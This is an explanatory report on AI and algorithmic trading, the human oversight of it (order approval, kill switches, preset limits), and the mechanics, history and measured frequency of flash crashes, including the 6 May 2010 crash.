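# AI trading, human oversight and flash crashes

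## Markets, algorithms and three kinds of human oversight

Algorithmic trading is trading in which a computer program decides the timing, price or size of orders. It is the usual way to trade on large exchanges. *AI and the stock market* (Goehmann, 2025) puts it at 60 to 70 per cent of trades, but does not name the market or the source of the estimate. AI trading is algorithmic trading in which the program's behaviour comes from training on data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Both can run faster than a person can follow, which is why regulators and researchers have long connected automated trading with flash crashes. A flash crash is a sudden, deep price fall that news about value does not explain and that mostly reverses within minutes or hours. The best-known case, on 6 May 2010, took nearly $1 trillion off the value of US shares within minutes.

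### How a sale moves a price

For each share, an exchange keeps an order book, which lists the waiting offers to buy and sell at stated prices. Suppose the lowest offer to sell a share is $10.02, and a pension fund and then a hedge fund each sell 1,000 shares by accepting waiting offers to buy.

| Buy offer | Shares wanted | Sold by the pension fund | Sold by the hedge fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10.00 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
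| $9.99 | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| $9.97 | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| $9.90 | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| $9.60 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| $9.00 | 600 | 0 | 300 |

The pension fund asks for an immediate sale at whatever price it can get. The exchange matches its order with the highest buy offer, then the next highest, until all 1,000 shares are sold. The last 200 sell for $9.90 each. The share price has fallen 1%, even though there is no new information about the company.

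The hedge fund's order, which is the same size, arrives a moment later, before anyone has placed new buy offers. It can be filled only from the offers the pension fund left, so its last 300 shares sell for $9.00, a further fall of 9%. Price impact, meaning how far the price moves for each share bought or sold, was one cent per 100 shares for the pension fund and nine cents per 100 for the hedge fund. It rose because the first order had used up liquidity, which is how much a trader can buy or sell quickly without moving the price much.

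In a calm market the hedge fund would probably have found a full book, because market makers would have refilled it. A market maker continuously offers both to buy and to sell, here perhaps at $10.00 and $10.02, and earns the two-cent difference when a buyer and a seller both accept. This works as long as buyers and sellers arrive in similar numbers. If only sellers come, the market maker accumulates shares that are losing value, so it makes sense to offer a lower price, bid for fewer shares, or cancel the offers and wait. Traders can withdraw their offers at any moment before a trade, so a book that looks deep at noon may be nearly empty a minute later, just when somebody needs to sell.

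### Flash crashes and ordinary fast falls

Prices also fall quickly for good reasons. If a drug company announces that its main product failed in trials, its shares may lose a third of their value in seconds. Buyers cancel their old offers, sellers take what is left, and the order book looks much as it does in the table. Afterwards, the price stays down because the company is worth less. In a flash crash, the company's value has not changed, so buyers return once they notice that the shares are cheap, and the price climbs most of the way back.

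Both parts of the definition are necessary. A rebound alone does not make a flash crash, because prices often recover a little after investors overreact to real news. The absence of public news is not enough either, since a price can fall permanently when well-informed holders sell before the public knows why.

Falls caused by false news are harder to classify. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) recount how a fake press release in 2000 cost the US technology company Emulex $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. The sellers had a reason to sell, but it was a false report and not news about value, so such a fall fits the definition if the price then recovers.

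Nobody can identify a flash crash in its first minute, because the definition requires a recovery that has not happened yet. Trading halts at that point, whether a person or a rule triggers them, are therefore based on a guess and will sometimes delay a justified fall in prices.

### Four kinds of automated trader

Fixed-rule algorithms follow instructions written by a programmer. A common one spreads a large order over the day in proportion to the market's trading volume, so that the seller gets close to the average price and avoids using up the buy orders in the order book, as the pension fund did. It computes each slice of the order almost instantly but places a new one only every few seconds or minutes. If the algorithm sells at a bad moment, an engineer can read the code and find out why.

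High-frequency firms place and cancel orders within thousandths of a second, and the fastest react within millionths. Many are market makers, which need speed partly so they can update their offers before other traders profit from prices that are slightly out of date. "High-frequency" refers only to the pace of trading. A high-frequency program can follow fixed rules or use a trained model, if the model is small enough to run in time.

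Systems trained by machine learning get their behaviour from data. Some only forecast, for instance the price a second from now. Others learn by reinforcement. The program tries actions, receives a score such as profit or low trading cost, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB) is a market-led body that writes conduct standards for wholesale markets. Its review *AI in Trading* (2026) describes an illustrative case in which two dealers separately use reinforcement learning to make markets in corporate bonds. Each program adjusts its prices, order sizes and the gap between its buying and selling prices, with limited human input. A small model of this sort decides in well under a thousandth of a second, a large one in perhaps a second. Such a model's behaviour is harder to predict than a written rule's, and it can change from week to week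 if the program keeps learning while it trades.

Language-model agents are AI traders in which a large language model reads information and chooses the orders. The designs that Wang and Saxena examined, 15 of them from academic research, typically divide the work among several copies of a model, which act as analyst, researcher, manager and trader. Each copy generates text piece by piece and may have to wait for the others, so a decision takes seconds at best and often minutes. That is too slow for much professional trading. In FMSB's example of a currency dealer, language models turn news, central bank data and analysts' reports into a signal, but the delay keeps them several steps away from any client or trading venue, and faster models do the pricing.

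A person needs about a quarter of a second to react to a change on a screen and several seconds to read and judge an order. All these times are rough estimates, and firms rarely publish their own. But a high-frequency program may be many thousands of times faster than its supervisor, while a language-model agent may well be slower.

### Approving, watching and setting limits

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each order before the program sends it. Whether this can work depends mostly on how many orders there are and how quickly they must be sent. Someone who spends five seconds on each order can approve 720 an hour. A market-making program that updates its offers 100 times a second produces 360,000 updates an hour, so it would need 500 people approving them full time. Each update would also reach the market at least five seconds late, which would make it useless to a market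 maker. A language-model agent that rebalances a portfolio twice a day is slow enough for a person to approve its orders, but this adds cost and inconvenience, and the person may stop reading the orders before approving them.

A human on the loop watches the system and can stop it, but does not approve each order. The usual tool is a kill switch, which immediately cancels a trader's waiting orders and blocks new ones. It limits the damage only once someone has understood what is happening and pressed it. If a faulty program sells 100 shares every hundredth of a second, and a supervisor needs ten seconds to notice, decide and press the switch, the program will have sold 100,000 shares by then.

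With preset limits, people use their judgement in advance by choosing a cap on order size, position or loss, which software outside the trading model then enforces. A cap of 20,000 shares would stop the faulty program after two seconds, even if nobody was watching. FMSB stresses the independence of these controls. They sit between the model and the market, so they work regardless of what the model has learned and even if nobody can explain its decisions.

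A firm's preset limits cap its own exposure but don't cover other traders' orders. If the pension fund and the hedge fund in the table had each had a cap of 1,000 shares, both would have stayed within it, and the price would still have dropped by 10%. Firms' limits bound the fall in the market only if few enough firms sell at once, or if somebody sets limits for the market as a whole.

Large firms generally combine human monitoring with preset limits, and officials do not expect a return to human approval of every order. In *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech, Breeden (2026) said that relying on a human in the loop for everything AI agents do is unlikely to be realistic.

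Which of these kinds of oversight can people keep over AI trading, given its speed and volume? A separate question is whether losing one of them makes flash crashes more frequent or deeper. Giving up approval of each order might make no difference to crashes if preset limits are just as effective. Even if every firm kept excellent control of its own programs, the programs together might produce a crash that no single firm caused. Frequency and depth could also move in opposite directions, for example if fast market makers absorbed most small shocks but all withdrew in a large one.

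### How much AI trading runs without approval

In wholesale markets, where banks, funds and dealers trade with one another, people had largely stopped approving individual orders before the present wave of AI arrived. FMSB reports that many firms rely on automated processes for most of their trading decisions. Its February 2026 review, based on discussions with practitioners among its members, found no AI that trades with full autonomy. Some of the AI it describes does not interact with the market at all, such as tools that draft research or turn a client's chat message into a trade ticket. Practitioners most often mention models that forecast prices and volumes, or estimate liquidity, for a conventional program that then places the orders. Other systems are more directly involved in trading and choose the venue or decide how to split an order. FMSB understands that nobody uses generative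 AI, which includes language models, directly for trading.

A trading system can be "not fully autonomous" and still place orders that no person has approved. In the currency dealer's system, reinforcement learning helps decide how to execute trades and how to shade the prices that clients see. Software checks each order against limits on position, size and price before it goes out. Human traders supervise the system and can intervene, but they don't approve individual orders. The FMSB review is the industry's description of itself. Breeden's statement in June 2026 that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research is not independent confirmation, because the speech cites the review as its evidence.

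Firms' answers to regulators are a separate source. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms' conduct, published their fourth survey of the subject in October 2026, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The 105 that completed the full questionnaire also described their AI agents:

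| What the firm's agents may do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support a decision that a person makes | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

A firm can appear in several rows. No more than 9% of firms used agents, or expected to within the coming year, for sensitive work such as executing trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers.

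These numbers support the view that agents seldom trade on their own in British finance, with some reservations. Two per cent of the 105 firms is only about two firms. The sample includes insurers and other businesses that may trade little, and the table covers agents for every purpose, most commonly office productivity and coding. A bank whose execution algorithm contains a trained model might not report it as an "agent", so the survey could miss the AI most directly involved in trading. DIGIT also reports that 94% of the full respondents had firm-wide AI policies or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring.

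According to The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*, the 2024 survey found that 2% of AI uses were fully autonomous and another 55% involved some automated decision-making. The 2026 figure of 2% is a share of firms, so the two figures cannot show that the level of autonomy has stayed the same.

Reports from the autumn of 2026 agree with the survey. The Chinese news article *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (凤凰网, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not allow AI to decide trades by itself. That must refer to the choice of what to buy or sell, since firms of this size routinely automate execution. Human traders told St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, that the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships would keep them in work for a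 while, though traders are not neutral judges of whether software can replace them. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, also considered the use of AI agents in systemically important functions limited. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee wants safeguards to develop as agents gain authority.

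Small investors have moved faster. In May 2026 the US broker Robinhood announced that customers could connect their own choice of AI agents to its trading platform. The launch statement, carried in FX News Group's *Robinhood launches Agentic Trading and Agentic Credit Card*, offered agents "direct access to Robinhood" without unofficial workarounds. Each agent works from a separate account and can reach only the money the customer has deposited there, according to Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026). The Information reported that the agent can carry out a strategy within that sum without a human approving each transaction. Customers can choose to approve every credit card charge by hand, but for share trades InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading* mentions only previews, "where appropriate", before the agent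 submits an order. The main safeguard is thus a preset limit, the deposit, rather than approval of each order.

Robinhood told the press that customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts by early July. The total had passed 150,000 by September, according to Wang and Saxena, who attribute the figure to the company. That is about one agent account for every 185 customers, based on the 27.7 million customers that The Information reported in the summer. The number of accounts is growing quickly, but any effect on prices depends on how much money the agents control, which shares they trade, and how many of them sell at the same moment. The deposit limits how much one customer can lose, but it doesn't stop thousands of agents from selling together.

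Robinhood is not the only firm to connect AI agents to live client accounts. Finance Magnates' *FCA's Landmark AI Review Lands After the Agents Already Arrived* counts at least ten brokers and platform vendors that did so in the first half of 2026, when no regulator had written rules aimed at the practice. Several of the largest US institutions restrict outside agents instead. 财联社's *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限* (2026), a Chinese news agency report, lists JPMorgan, Citigroup and Bank of America, along with the broker Charles Schwab, which blocks unauthorised agents that try to log in as customers. Schwab plans a controlled connection that would let an outside model read balances and investment research but not transfer money.

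## How a flash crash unfolds

In a flash crash, earlier sales cause later ones. A large order pushes the price down, market makers pull back, and the falling price triggers sell orders from traders who had not planned to sell that day. The 10% fall described earlier was different because the pension fund and the hedge fund sold one after the other by coincidence.

### The feedback loop

Suppose a fund sells a large block of shares and the price drops 2%. Market makers now hold more shares than they want, so they cut back their offers to buy. This thins the order book, and a sale of the same size moves the price more than it did before.

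Meanwhile, the 2% fall triggers sales by other traders. Some have left stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once the price drops to a chosen level. Others bought with borrowed money and must sell to satisfy the lender, and some programs sell because the price is falling. The order book now has fewer buy orders than it did before the first sale, so these sales push the price down again, which triggers more selling.

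How bad this gets depends on feedback strength, written g, which is the further price fall that each 1% fall causes through the selling it sets off. If g is 0.5, a first fall of 2% causes another 1%, which causes another 0.5%, and so on. Adding up the rounds gives

total fall = first fall × (1 + g + g² + g³ + …) = first fall / (1 − g)

as long as g is below 1.

| Round | g = 0.5 | g = 0.8 | g = 1 |
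|---|---|---|---|
| First fall | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Second | 1% | 1.6% | 2% |
| Third | 0.5% | 1.28% | 2% |
| Fourth | 0.25% | 1.02% | 2% |
| All rounds together | 4% | 10% | no limit |

The fall has no limit only in the model, where nothing inside the loop stops it. A real price cannot go below zero, and buyers normally step in long before that. The total fall grows faster as g approaches 1. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 deepens the fall from 4% to 5%, but raising g from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles it from 10% to 20%.

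In practice g changes during a crash, because it is the number of shares a 1% fall makes people sell multiplied by the percentage each share sold moves the price. The pension fund's order moved the price of a $10 share by one cent, or 0.1%, for every 100 shares. If each 1% fall set off sales of 500 shares, g would be 0.5. The hedge fund's order reached a depleted order book and moved the price nine times as far per share. With that book, the same 500 shares would make g 4.5. If enough market makers leave, a market can therefore go from stable to runaway without anyone becoming more eager to sell.

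The formula does not include speed. Fast traders go through the same rounds in less time, which by itself makes the fall quicker but no deeper. Speed can still deepen the fall indirectly, because the buyers who end a flash crash need time to notice the low price, check that there is no bad news and send an order. If a round takes a few thousandths of a second, most of them cannot do this before it ends.

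### Where people and rules can cut the loop

The simplest option is for the first seller to sell more slowly or set a minimum price. Investors can also set a minimum price on their stop-loss orders, though they then risk not selling at all. An exchange can require market makers to keep offering to buy, but they would accumulate losses in a falling market and will want payment for this in calmer times. The exchange can also pause trading to give buyers time to arrive.

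Some controls that protect a single firm can make a flash crash worse. A loss limit that makes a program sell its holdings protects the firm but adds a seller to the market. A position limit that stops a market maker from buying leaves fewer buy orders in the market, and so does a kill switch, because the orders it cancels include offers to buy. A firm can therefore control its own programs well and still raise g for everyone else.

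### 6 May 2010

The official account of the 2010 crash comes from the staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They released their main findings on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the official account for much of the story in their 2017 paper, *The Flash Crash*. All times here are Eastern.

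Share prices had been falling all day amid worries about Greek government debt. The trouble started in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. By 2:30 p.m. the waiting offers to buy E-minis had shrunk to less than half their early-morning total. Two minutes later the mutual fund company Waddell & Reed began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned against further losses.

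The company used an algorithm that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. It would try to sell 900 contracts after a minute in which 10,000 changed hands, and 4,500 after a minute in which 50,000 did. This is sensible when high volume means that many people want to buy, but high volume didn't mean that on that afternoon.

High-frequency firms were among the first buyers. They rarely hold much for long, so they soon tried to sell again, largely to one another. The joint report found that in the 14 seconds up to 2:45:27 p.m., they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading in the E-mini, but bought only about 200 net. The report compares this to a game of hot potato. It created a second feedback loop, through volume instead of price. The algorithm's formula counted each of these trades as new volume, so the algorithm sold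 faster even though the market had not absorbed its earlier sales.

Other firms bought the cheap futures and sold either the matching shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. Their trades spread the selling pressure from the futures market in Chicago to the stock market. By 2:45:28 the algorithm had sold about 35,000 E-mini contracts, and buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the E-mini book, under 1% of the level at the start of the day. The contract's price had fallen nearly 5% in three and a half minutes.

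At that moment, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) stopped the loop. It was set to pause trading if a chain of stop orders was about to move the E-mini's price by more than six index points, roughly half a per cent. For five seconds traders could place, change and cancel orders, but nobody could trade. The exchange then matched the accumulated orders in an auction, as it did every morning, and reopened. Prices steadied at once and soon began to climb, and by 3:08 p.m. the E-mini was nearly back to its price before the drop. The first buyers to return were probably programs, because five seconds is barely long enough for a person to read a screen.

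The worst disruption in individual shares came after the pause in Chicago. Many market makers' systems had stopped automatically when prices moved beyond set thresholds. Staff then had to decide whether the data were right, how much risk the firm had already taken on, and whether the exchanges would later cancel the trades. Some firms resumed with more cautious prices and some left the market. These separate pauses removed buyers while selling continued, whereas the pause in Chicago had kept buyers and sellers in one place until they could meet.

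Once the real offers were gone, market orders were matched with "stub quotes". These were offers at absurd prices, such as one cent, that market makers posted to meet a formal duty to quote and never expected anyone to accept. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) quotes an earlier study, which reports that Accenture, a consulting company, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. At the other extreme, Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000 a share. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Many came from small investors, whose stop-loss orders had turned into orders to sell at any price. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

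Human decisions also contributed to the crash. People at the fund company decided to sell and chose an algorithm with no price limit. Within the previous year, the same firm had made another sale of this size using some manual trading and several algorithms that did consider price and time. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours then, compared with about 20 minutes for the sale on 6 May.

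### The dispute over causes

CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, told officials that its markets had functioned properly that day. It put total volume in the June E-mini at 5.7 million contracts, which makes the 75,000-contract sale about 1.3% of the day's trading. CME is not a neutral source, but the timing of the sale also shows that its size alone cannot have caused the crash. The algorithm kept selling until about 2:51 p.m. and sold its last 40,000 contracts, more than half the order, while prices were rising. The supply of buyers had changed in the meantime.

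Kirilenko and co-authors had records that identified the account behind every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May. Among more than 15,000 accounts, they looked for those that bought and sold throughout the day but held little at any moment. They classed the 16 most active as High Frequency Traders and the rest, about 190 on a typical day, as Market Makers. As a group, the High Frequency Traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the Market Makers never more than 1,500. While the price was falling, large investors who were net sellers for the day sold about 34,000 more contracts than large net buyers bought. The High Frequency Traders and Market Makers could not have absorbed that many. Most of the contracts went to traders who probably sold shares at the same time, which is how the fall spread to the stock market.

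The study then compared, second by second, how each group's holdings moved with the price. During the fall, the pattern for the High Frequency Traders was statistically much the same as on the three days before, while the pattern for the Market Makers changed. This goes against the popular picture of high-frequency firms suddenly fleeing the market, but it doesn't show that they were harmless. Kirilenko and colleagues also report that shortly before the pause, these firms aggressively sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, while the price dropped further.

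The ordinary habits of High Frequency Traders may be part of the problem. On the three normal days, they made 34% of the sales that accepted a waiting offer to buy, but 55% of such sales just before the best buying price moved down. They were quick to take the last good offers, and they behaved similarly on 6 May. This strategy costs slower traders a little money in a calm market, but when few offers remain, it could well speed up the fall in prices.

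In a draft of the paper, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse by how they responded to the selling. The published version draws no causal conclusion from its comparison of holdings and prices. Its data also leave out orders that never led to a trade, so they cannot show who cancelled offers and when. The paper is also not an independent check on the official account, because the regulators' staff based part of their narrative on its preliminary analysis.

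In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded futures from Hounslow in west London. US regulators accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before they trade, so that others misjudge supply and demand. Fortune (2015) reported that it was the first time US regulators had alleged manipulation in connection with the crash. According to the complaint by the CFTC (2015), Sarao had a program that typically kept four to six exceptionally large sell orders in the order book, each one price step from the next. Anyone looking at the book would have expected heavy selling.

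Sarao later pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud. In November 2016 a court ordered him to pay more than $38 million, and he admitted contributing to an extreme order book imbalance on the day of the crash, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). Hedgeweek's summary of the findings puts his program's orders at $170 million to over $200 million, or 20 to 29% of all sell orders in the book.

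Those are large shares, but the admission came in a settlement, and contributing to an imbalance is much less than causing a crash. The timing also weakens the claim that Sarao caused it. His program cancelled its orders at 2:40 p.m. Eastern, about a minute before the steepest part of the fall, so any effect on that part would have had to come from what the orders had done earlier, for example by discouraging buyers.

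Aldrich and co-authors tested that possibility by checking whether an imbalance between buy and sell orders far from the current price predicts where the price goes next. Their records of the E-mini order book covered ten price levels on each side and were accurate to a thousandth of a second. They found little or no relationship, and any effect was minuscule. Because Sarao's orders were that far from the current price, the researchers judged that he was highly unlikely to have caused the crash and that the official explanation was consistent with the data. They could not rule out that some trading programs used those distant orders as a signal, because nobody outside the firms knows how the programs worked.

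The study also examined the time stamps of publicly reported share trades and found that SPY trades were reported late as the crash began, with the delay growing over time. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labelled as delayed, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Aldrich and colleagues did not know whether the delay was a result of frantic trading or a cause of it. If traders withdrew because they could no longer trust the prices on their screens, and returned once they knew which reports were old, then the five-second pause deserves less credit for the recovery than it usually gets.

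Another explanation concerns the links between markets. Normally, if a contract gets cheap in Chicago, traders buy it there and sell the equivalent in New York, so a large seller in one market indirectly reaches buyers in the other. Menkveld and Yueshen argue in *The Flash Crash* (2019) that this trade broke down, so the fund company could sell only to local buyers. According to INSEAD Knowledge, prices were no longer aligned across trading venues just before the crash, and the first shares to show the problem were also the first to crash. The paper calls its evidence suggestive. The breakdown would fit the official account, as another reason why each contract sold moved the price so far.

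On balance, a big, badly paced sale into an already thin market explains most of the crash. Sarao's orders may have thinned the market a bit more. High-frequency firms behaved roughly as they did every day, but the market would probably have fallen less with more patient buyers in their place.

### US Treasuries in 2014 and sterling in 2016

Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m. on 15 October 2014, the yield on the ten-year US government bond fell by 0.16 percentage points and then rebounded, with no news to account for it. Bond prices rise when yields fall, so the price spiked and then fell back, the reverse of a flash crash. The price moved by well under 2%, which was small compared with the 2010 crash but extraordinary for what may be the world's most heavily traded bond market.

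A joint staff report by five US agencies, published in July 2015, found no single cause. Weak retail sales figures an hour earlier had led investors to reconsider their bets on interest rates, and heavy trading followed while the order book was already thinning. Firms that trade their own money with automated systems did more than half of the trading. They stayed in the market but offered smaller quantities. Bank dealers, who combined automated and manual trading, mostly responded by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices. Both responses made each trade move the price further.

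Sterling fell about 9% against the dollar just after midnight in London on 7 October 2016 and regained much of the loss within minutes. In the official report, published in January 2017, a committee of central bankers at the Bank for International Settlements described the event as one more in a series of such episodes in fast electronic markets.

The committee emphasized that the pound fell at an hour when few people trade sterling. The fall triggered stop-loss orders and forced banks that had sold options on the currency to sell pounds to limit their risk. This is close to a textbook case of a feedback loop, since both kinds of selling grow as the price falls. Some automated systems widened the gap between their buying and selling prices or stopped offering prices altogether.

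CME paused its sterling futures, as it had paused the E-mini six years before, but this time the pause may have made the crash worse. The much larger market in the currency itself stayed open. Programs there that relied on the futures price lost one of their reference points, which seems to have led some of them to stop trading.

People were on duty that night, but the report suggests that their presence didn't help much. They had less experience of trading sterling, lower risk limits and less knowledge of how particular algorithms behaved, which the committee thought had probably amplified the move. A human on the loop needs to understand the program well enough to know when to overrule it, and needs enough authority to buy when others are selling.

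### The crash of 1962

A flash crash does not require computers. On Monday 28 May 1962, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 5.7%. It fell further on Tuesday morning, then recovered to close 4.7% above Monday's close. The market was shut for a holiday on Wednesday, and by Thursday evening the index was slightly above the previous Friday's level.

Clerks and brokers on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange carried out the orders by hand. The ticker tape, which printed each trade for investors across the country, fell more than an hour behind, so people were selling without knowing the current price. Traders who received late reports in 2010 had a somewhat similar problem. Brokers demanded more cash from customers who had bought with borrowed money, and those who could not pay had to sell. The exchange's market makers were people, called specialists,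 who had a duty to keep trading orderly. The SEC later found that their conduct varied widely from one share to another, but it could not isolate a cause of the crash.

Unlike in 2010, the fall and recovery took days instead of minutes, which is too long for a flash crash in the strict sense. The recovery also did not last, and by late June the Dow was below its level on that Monday. But people handled every order, so human involvement in each trade was not enough to stop selling from causing more selling.

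## How often flash crashes happen

Flash crashes happen many times a day or once every few years, depending on the definition. A researcher has to decide how far and how fast a price must fall, which markets to search, and whether to check for news and for a recovery. Most counts skip at least one of these two checks, so they include justified falls. Many also include sudden rises.

### Fixed thresholds

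The simplest rule for counting flash crashes sets a minimum size and a maximum time. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) searched share prices on several exchanges between 2006 and 2011. They counted a fall if the price ticked down at least ten times without ticking up and lost more than 0.8%, all in under 1.5 seconds. They counted rises by the same rule in reverse. They found 18,520 events, or at least 12 per trading day on average, with falls and rises about equally common.

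These events are small enough that a drop of just over 40 cents in a $50 share counts as one. Johnson and colleagues were interested in them because they end before a person can react. The sizes of events lasting a second or more followed a power law, in which larger events are steadily rarer, but the pattern broke down once the researchers included shorter events. They took this as a sign that markets behave differently at speeds where only machines can respond.

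But a fast price change does not require a fast decision. An exchange fills a large order almost instantly, even if a person spent all morning deciding to place it. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) cites an earlier finding by the same group that 60% of such events in 2007 and 2008 were each set off by a single large order. The people or programs that placed those orders could have decided as slowly as the pension fund in the order book example.

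Henrichs and co-authors applied the same 0.8% rule to 100 heavily traded US shares. They found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. However, 444 of the 2021 events happened in American Airlines shares on 28 January, during a short squeeze, when traders who have bet against a share rush to buy it back. Without those events, the 2021 total is 1,017, still nearly double the 2014 figure. Only 81 companies are on both years' lists, and a fixed threshold is easier to cross in a volatile year, regardless of who is trading.

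The rule also doesn't test whether prices recover, so it would be wrong to call all 1,461 events flash crashes. When Henrichs and colleagues followed prices for up to 100 trades after each event, most at first stayed at the level they had just reached, and only a few bounced back after a single trade. In a busy share, 100 trades may take only seconds, so the researchers would have missed slower recoveries.

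The gap between buying and selling prices typically widened before an event, and most events came just after the market opened or closed, when order books are thin. Henrichs and colleagues conclude that a brief shortage of liquidity is probably the main cause, and that it matters little whether a high-frequency firm, another algorithm or a person cancelled the offers.

### Extreme price movements

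Other researchers use a relative threshold. They divide the day into ten-second intervals and call the largest 0.1% of price changes "extreme price movements". A US trading day of six and a half hours has 2,340 such intervals, so the average share has two or three extreme movements a day whatever happens in the market. If prices become twice as volatile, the threshold doubles too. The count therefore cannot show whether crashes are becoming more common, but it gives researchers a large sample for studying who buys and sells during extreme movements.

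*High frequency trading and extreme price movements* (Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues, 2018) found that, during such movements, high-frequency traders on average bought when others were selling and sold when others were buying. It found little evidence that these traders cause the movements. Their stabilising effect was limited to movements in a single share. When several shares moved sharply at once, high-frequency traders took more liquidity than they supplied.

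Using records that identified the type of trader behind each trade, Bellia, Christensen and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern among designated market makers, firms that have agreed with an exchange to keep offering to buy and sell. These firms supplied liquidity when selling was concentrated in one share, but used it up when several shares fell together, leaving slower traders to do the buying.

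The result for single shares is less certain. Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019) studied 74 Nasdaq shares from 2008 to 2010 and shortened the interval to 1.5 seconds. By their measure of buying and selling, high-frequency traders made the falls significantly worse, which contradicts Brogaard and colleagues. However, the overall evidence on how these traders behaved around such crashes was ambiguous. The two results may differ because the same firms sell in the first second and buy a few seconds later, so a ten-second window would show them as net buyers.

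### The drift-burst test

A 1% fall in five minutes is unusual on a quiet afternoon and unremarkable in a panic. Christensen, Oomen and Renò (2020), in *The drift burst hypothesis*, designed a test that takes this into account. Leaving aside sudden jumps, they describe a price change over a very short time as

dX = μ dt + σ dW

where X is the logarithm of the price, μ is the drift, which pushes the price steadily in one direction, and σ is the volatility, which scales the random movements dW. Over a short time Δ, drift moves the price by about μΔ and volatility by about σ√Δ. If Δ becomes 100 times shorter, the drift's part shrinks 100-fold but the volatility's part only tenfold. Over a few minutes, drift is therefore normally too small to notice.

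In a drift burst, μ grows without bound as time t approaches a moment τ, for example in proportion to 1/(τ − t)^α, with α between ½ and 1. The drift's contribution then shrinks in proportion to Δ^(1−α), more slowly than √Δ, so the drift can dominate the random movements. If the drift changes direction after τ, the price path looks like a flash crash. If it stops instead, the price stays at the new level it quickly reached.

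The test produces a number, T, by comparing the drift over roughly the last five minutes with the volatility over roughly the last 25. Without a burst, T roughly follows a standard bell curve, so values above 4 or below -4 are very rare. Christensen and colleagues calculated T every five seconds for six heavily traded futures contracts: the E-mini, the euro, crude oil, gold, corn and the ten-year US Treasury note. The data cover 2012 to 2017, except for the E-mini data, which start in 2010 to include that year's crash.

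| T must exceed | E-mini bursts, 2010–2017 | E-mini bursts per year | Bursts in all six contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 549 | 69 | 5,010 |
| 4.5 | 202 | 25 | 2,101 |
| 5.0 | 78 | 10 | 933 |
| 5.5 | 29 | 4 | 399 |
| 6.0 | 11 | 1.4 | 167 |

Depending on the threshold, the researchers count more than one burst a week or fewer than two a year in the same data for the same contract. They expect almost no false alarms even at the lower thresholds. Their headline figure of about one burst a week is the average across the six contracts at a threshold of 4.5. Most bursts moved the price by between 0.25% and 2%, and only a handful moved it by 3% to 8%.

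Of the 2,101 bursts at that threshold, 949 were falls, and in 670 of these the price rose over the next five minutes. Christensen and colleagues say that such reversals can count as flash crashes. Any rise counts as a reversal here, and on average prices regained only about 23% of the initial move in those five minutes. Some will have recovered the rest later, but requiring most of the fall to reverse would give a much lower number. In the E-mini, reversals were stronger after falls with heavy trading, as one would expect if the sellers had been in a hurry rather than better informed.

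### Trading pauses

Since 2013, the US circuit breaker for single stocks, Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD), has paused trading in a stock for five minutes when its price stays at the edge of its permitted band. The exchanges' latest yearly count, in the LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), is 10,763 pauses in 2025, or 43 per trading day. That was 22.5% more than the 8,787 in 2024, which was up 12.8% on 2023.

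Few of these pauses involve well-known companies. About 65% of the 2025 pauses were in shares priced at $3 or more that were outside the main large-company indices. The roughly 1,000 largest companies together had less than one pause a day in either year. The count includes pauses after price rises and after real news, such as a failed drug trial.

The number of pauses also depends heavily on the details of the rule. In *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the "Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan*, Hughes studied a change to how exchanges set a share's first reference price of the day when there is no opening auction. The frequency of pauses fell by more than 75% after the change took effect. Someone looking only at the number of pauses might have concluded that the market had become much calmer.

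### The trend as algorithms took over

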